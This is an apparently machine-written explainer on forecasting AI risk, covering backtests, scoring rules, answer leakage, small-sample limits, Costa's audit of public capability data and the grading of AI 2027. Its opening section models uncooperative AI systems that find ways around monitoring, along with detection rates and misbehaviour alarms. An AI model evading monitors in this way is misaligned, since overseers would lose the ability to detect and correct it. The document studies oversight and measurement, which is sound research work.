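The central estimate starts with an uncooperative share of 5%. Monitoring detects half of it, so testers observe 2.5%. They would still observe 2.5% if the true share doubled to 10% and monitoring detected only a quarter of it. In the model, cooperative AI and humans improve the monitoring, uncooperative AI finds ways around it, and growing complexity makes everything harder to observe. With no change in policy, the central estimate of the uncooperative share rises to about 25%.

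EleutherAI tested a simple alarm on many simulated futures, of which 35% ended well. The alarm sounds if observed misbehaviour is above today's level when AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. After an alarm, 29% of the futures ended well, compared with 60% without one. These figures imply that the alarm sounded in about 88% of the bad futures, but also in about two-thirds of the good ones.

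The same check is more accurate when AI contributes five times as much as humans. At that point, 22% of futures with an alarm end well, compared with 79% of those without one. At EleutherAI's assumed pace, however, AI reaches that level about a year later. Among the futures in which the uncooperative share eventually passes 20%, the fastest quarter pass it within about five months of AI matching the human contribution, so the more accurate alarm would come too late for them. Even a clean record is weak reassurance, because every good future in the sample had a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of its own.

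The model also assumes, generously, that monitoring can miss uncooperative work but never leads to cooperative work being corrected by mistake. It therefore includes no harm from false accusations and can't show how much useful work a stricter detector would destroy. EleutherAI lists this among the limitations and does not claim to have built a working warning system. Several of the most important inputs, including how well uncooperative behaviour spreads from one generation of AI to the next, rest on little evidence.

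EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends keeping old models and testing them again with newer audits to find out how much the detector misses. If successive audits of one old model found misbehaviour in 2.5%, 4%, 4.8% and then 5% of its tasks, the true rate would probably be close to 5%, and the original audit would have caught about half. EleutherAI did find that newer audits of the same Anthropic models reported more misbehaviour. The newer audits may be catching more real cases or wrongly flagging more innocent behaviour, so someone has to check a sample of the new cases by hand.

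## Testing whether a forecasting method can be trusted

The rule for acting on an alarm works only if the probabilities are roughly right. Suppose a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If a method gives a 20% chance to dangers that prove real only 5% of the time, developers who trust it will hold back models they should have released. The usual check is a *backtest*, in which a forecaster applies the method using only data from before a past date and compares the forecasts with what happened next.

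### Running a backtest

The forecaster picks a cut-off date, sets aside everything that became known later, fits the method to the rest, and records a probability for a fixed period after the cut-off. Then the forecaster moves the cut-off forward and repeats the process. Two scores are common:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. With both scores, forecasters get the best expected result by giving the probability they believe. The scores differ most on near-certain forecasts. If an event happens that one forecaster put at 10% and another at 1%, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, but their log scores are 2.3 and 4.6. The log score is therefore better for detecting a method that all but ruled out a real danger.

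OpenAI's threshold crossings since April 2025 are enough for a small backtest of the Poisson formula with a Jeffreys prior. The probabilities in the table are new calculations based on the recognition dates, not published figures.

| Cut-off | Chance of a crossing within four months | Did one occur? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2025 | 65% | No | 0.42 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 46% | Yes | 0.30 |
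| Mid-April 2026 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Mid-August 2026 | 54% | Yes | 0.21 |

The average is 0.29. A score means little without a simple baseline, such as answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The formula did worse than that, as the AI 2025 survey narrowly did on OpenAI's risk ratings. But whether the formula beats the baseline depends on the choice of period. With six-month periods starting in mid-October 2025 and mid-April 2026, it gives 65% and 64%, a crossing occurs both times, and the average score is 0.13.

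A yes-or-no score can also hide large errors in a forecast of a date or a quantity. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) avoids this by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. A forecaster who names a single date with certainty and is off by six months gets a CRPS of six months.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can rank forecasters in opposite orders. They had about 28 language models forecast events in a simulated strategy game. On the longest-range questions, more capable models did better by the Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy, but worse by CRPS, with a correlation of −0.42. The stronger models had raised their highest estimates to follow a growth trend that later broke. Anyone who extrapolates exponential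 growth in AI capabilities could make the same error, and a question about one threshold might not reveal it.

### How the answer leaks in

Using corrected scores can easily let later knowledge into a backtest. METR lowered some of its time horizons in March 2026, so a backtest with a cut-off in January 2026 has to use the values available then, including the mistakes. This requires dated copies of the data, since a web page may show only the latest version.

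A test also leaks the answer if its threshold was written after the event. Anterola and colleagues proposed their minimum cyber threshold, the 32-step attack, after two models had completed it. The threshold may be sensible, but they chose it when they already knew the date that a method would have to "predict", April 2026.

Forecasters can also try several methods and keep the one that fits, which is as misleading as trying many predictors. They can avoid being misled by using early data to choose the method, the score and the length of the forecast period, then testing that choice once on later data.

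Written sources need particular care. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems forecast past events using only news published by a given date. An article labelled with too early a date could reveal the outcome, so the researchers checked publication records and screened the questions for leaks. They also used all the forecasts about any one event either for training or for testing, never both. Even with these precautions, a language model may still have learned the outcome during training, and human experts already know which models turned out to be dangerous.

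### What a few outcomes can prove

Even a backtest with no leaks proves little when there are few outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of a series of events that really happen 80% of the time. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting such an error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent events needed is then

n = {[1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))] / (q − p)}²

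With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, n is about 42. At its pace of four crossings in 20 months, OpenAI would need more than 17 years to cross that many thresholds, and it has only two left.

Showing that one forecaster is better than another can take even longer. If events happen 60% of the time, someone who always answers 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and someone who always answers 80% has 0.28. It would take about 190 events to show that this gap wasn't luck, because the two forecasters would tie if 70% of the events happened, which is only ten points above the true rate.

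A single outcome is much more informative about extreme forecasts than about moderate ones. If one method gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 50%, and the event happened, that outcome favours the 50% forecast by 50 to 1.

These numbers hold only if the events are independent, and crossings by the same generation of models rarely are. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to each of five events, and four happen. If the events are independent, the chance of at least four is only 3%, so the forecasts look much too low. But suppose there is a 30% chance of a general surge in AI progress, and each event has a 90% chance of happening in a surge and about a 4% chance otherwise. Each event still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of at least four is now 28%, so the result is hardly more surprising than a single event happening after a 30% forecast.

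If every pair of events has the same correlation r, a common approximation for how many independent events they are worth is

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.8, five events provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. The formula's result can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many events there are. With a correlation of only 0.1, even a thousand questions about AI would provide less evidence than ten independent ones, so asking more questions about the same surge can't replace waiting for different circumstances.

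### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data couldn't support the planned analysis. The resulting single-author preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audits those data up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 AI systems, 35 of them *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download them. The obvious way to forecast capability from computing power requires systems with both a known amount of training compute and a METR time horizon, and only seven systems have both.

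| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| In the audit | 27 | 35 |
| Known training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

None of the closed systems from 2026 in the audit has a public figure for training compute, so the information is missing for the models that matter most to a forecaster. A forecaster who fitted a line through the seven complete cases couldn't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, better data or changes in testing, even if the line looked smooth.

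Most of the results also come from one source. Costa counted 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Only six of the 71 came from peer-reviewed publications. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542, and 1/0.542 is about 1.85, so the record is less diverse than one split evenly between two sources. METR's 52 results are useful, but they aren't 52 independent checks, because an error in METR's tasks or fitting method could affect them all.

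Costa also examined what happens when a test changes. Seven systems had time horizons from both versions of METR's test, 1.0 and 1.1. Costa fitted

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change. Costa estimated the slope, b, at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, and a doubling time of four months becomes 3.3 months, with a range of 2.9 to 3.9 months across the interval. A forecaster who combines old-version scores for early models with new-version scores for later ones could mistake part of this change for faster progress.

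Seven systems are too few to measure the distortion well. With seven, the chance of detecting a distortion reaches 80% only if the distortion is about 25% or larger. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% distortion, METR would need about 31 systems tested on both versions, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Costa's simple fit also treats the old horizons as exact, though METR's error ranges for them are wide.

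The choice of scale can matter as much as the data. Costa compared the scores of six systems on MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 on a logit scale, which suits scores with a fixed maximum, but 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. Detecting a 10% distortion on the logit scale would take about 23 systems scored on both benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so one conversion is unlikely to hold for every model.

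Costa chose the 62 systems by hand and lists four that the audit left out. The 73% therefore describes this collection, not AI testing as a whole, and would have been lower if Costa had gathered more results from elsewhere. A hand-picked sample can still show that a problem exists. These data provide at most seven points for fitting compute against time horizons. Developers may have much fuller private records, but outside forecasters can't use them.

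Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly. Their training compute is known and anyone can keep a copy, so METR could run the same 31 models on every future version of its test. This would fill the gap in the compute data and link the versions. It wouldn't fully solve the problem for the strongest models, which are closed.

### Substitutes for real outcomes

Because AI systems have rarely crossed dangerous-capability thresholds, researchers test forecasting methods on other outcomes. Benchmarks offer the most data. Pimpale and colleagues backtested their methods on six benchmarks, and Apollo Research compared its precursor tests with direct tests of scheming. Both checks compare test scores with other test scores, so even a perfect result would not show how much harm a high score implies.

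In a simulation, researchers know the outcome exactly, including when a trend changes. Merrill and colleagues created 50 artificial epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them. The language models saw 60 steps of the rise and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models again made worse forecasts by CRPS, with a correlation of −0.62. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth but kept the sudden drop, more capable models made better forecasts (0.61). This comparison shows that the combination of fast growth and a sudden drop caused the worse forecasts, which would be hard to establish from real events.

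Merrill and colleagues then found a similar pattern in 1,339 series of measles cases from American states between 1928 and 1962, but not in influenza, whose outbreaks rose less steeply. People forecasting AI capabilities can also simulate an onset and check whether a method warns in time, but so far there have been too few real onsets to show whether the simulation resembles them.

A forecasting method can be tested without waiting by having it forecast real past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Ye and colleagues tested 12 AI models this way on 230 events that people had bet on in a prediction market. Access to date-stamped news improved every model's forecasts, but the best model still did worse than the market, with a Brier score of 0.546 compared with 0.498 (lower is better). Most questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no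 questions. The market is a demanding baseline because its prices reflect what informed people believed at the time.

However, these were general news events, and the researchers removed questions with too little trading or news coverage. A dangerous capability inside an AI company may get little of either, so skill at forecasting well-covered public events doesn't tell us much about forecasting secret ones.

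None of these substitutes tests the step from score to harm. The earlier example combined a 60% chance that a model passes a test with a 30% chance of danger if one does and a 5% chance if none does, which gave an overall chance of danger of 20%. Even if years of backtests confirmed the 60%, the 30% might really be anything from 5% to 60%, which would put the overall chance anywhere from 5% to 38%. Trials with human participants and careful studies of real incidents would narrow that range more than another benchmark backtest.

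### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might come to automate AI research and then reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its forecasters began checking the scenario before that date by estimating how fast events were moving compared with it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assigns each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

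OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. The rise took six months instead of about two, so it happened at a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 85%.

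Overall, the group estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final acceleration runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those waiting times by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted its estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% depends on the group's choice to average the predictions by category first. It did this because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered too much weight for one subject. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The original publication also included a curve by mistake, which affects the comparison with METR's measurements of coding tasks. Those measurements were growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of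 a central run of the group's model.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75%, which implied that AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would imply early 2028. But the three had also changed what they graded. They dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one that had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also replaced one estimate of how much AI speeds up research with two. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore reflect the change in what was graded rather than faster progress.

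The forecast for that research speed-up received one of the lowest marks. One of the forecasters said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that a figure of 17% mostly reflected a change of mind about the level of the speed-up, not about how fast it was growing. METR's report on Anthropic changed the assessment three months after the August grading. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which put the actual speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

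Kokotajlo's August model gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. If this counts as a miss, the model's log score is at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better). But if the total acceleration was only 1.3, METR's low figure, AI's contribution was about 1.24, and the model might not have missed. Forecasters therefore have to score this outcome as a range too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no strong conclusions.

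Grading the pace gives feedback years before the final dates arrive. It also assumes that being early or late on revenue and benchmarks says something about being early or late on superintelligence. An older forecast shows how this can fail. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of its disputed assumptions held up well, but its central date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Good marks on the inputs would have given false confidence in the date. (Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so even that verdict relies on newer forecasts.)

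Whether the scenario looks accurate also depends on the measure used. METR's test results kept up with one version of the scenario, but Naam found slow growth on real tasks at OpenAI, far behind what that version predicted.

The greatest weakness is that the forecasters graded themselves. They chose the measures, the weights and the starting values, and they could see how each choice affected the result. They did choose the lowest of their three averages for the first grading, disclose the error in their graph and publish the individual marks. But in August, Kokotajlo drew some confidence from the fact that three methods gave nearly the same date, although he had chosen the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that he and his colleagues may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

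An outside grader isn't automatically stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged in September 2025 that reality was only about a month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August had essentially come true. The scenario's own forecasters later marked its mid-2025 coding prediction as a clear miss. Forecasters would do better to fix the measures and weights when they publish, have someone else grade the forecast, and have a simple trend line graded in the same way. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026, so beating other forecasters in that period may show little more than a general expectation of fast progress.

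### What a forecast must state

Costa recommends that every dated forecast report its target, test version, testing conditions, data sources and plan for a backtest. For a dangerous capability, a checkable forecast should state:

- the exact wording and version of the threshold, who will judge it, and what happens if the company withdraws it
- whether the date refers to the onset, the first adequate test or the public announcement
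- a probability for a fixed period, or a full range of dates with probabilities
- the version of each test, the tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and the method for converting older scores
- the date of the data, with a saved copy, and which cases share a developer, a source or a cause
- the chance of passing the test and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous, as separate numbers
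- the score, the simple baseline and the person who will do the scoring, all chosen in advance
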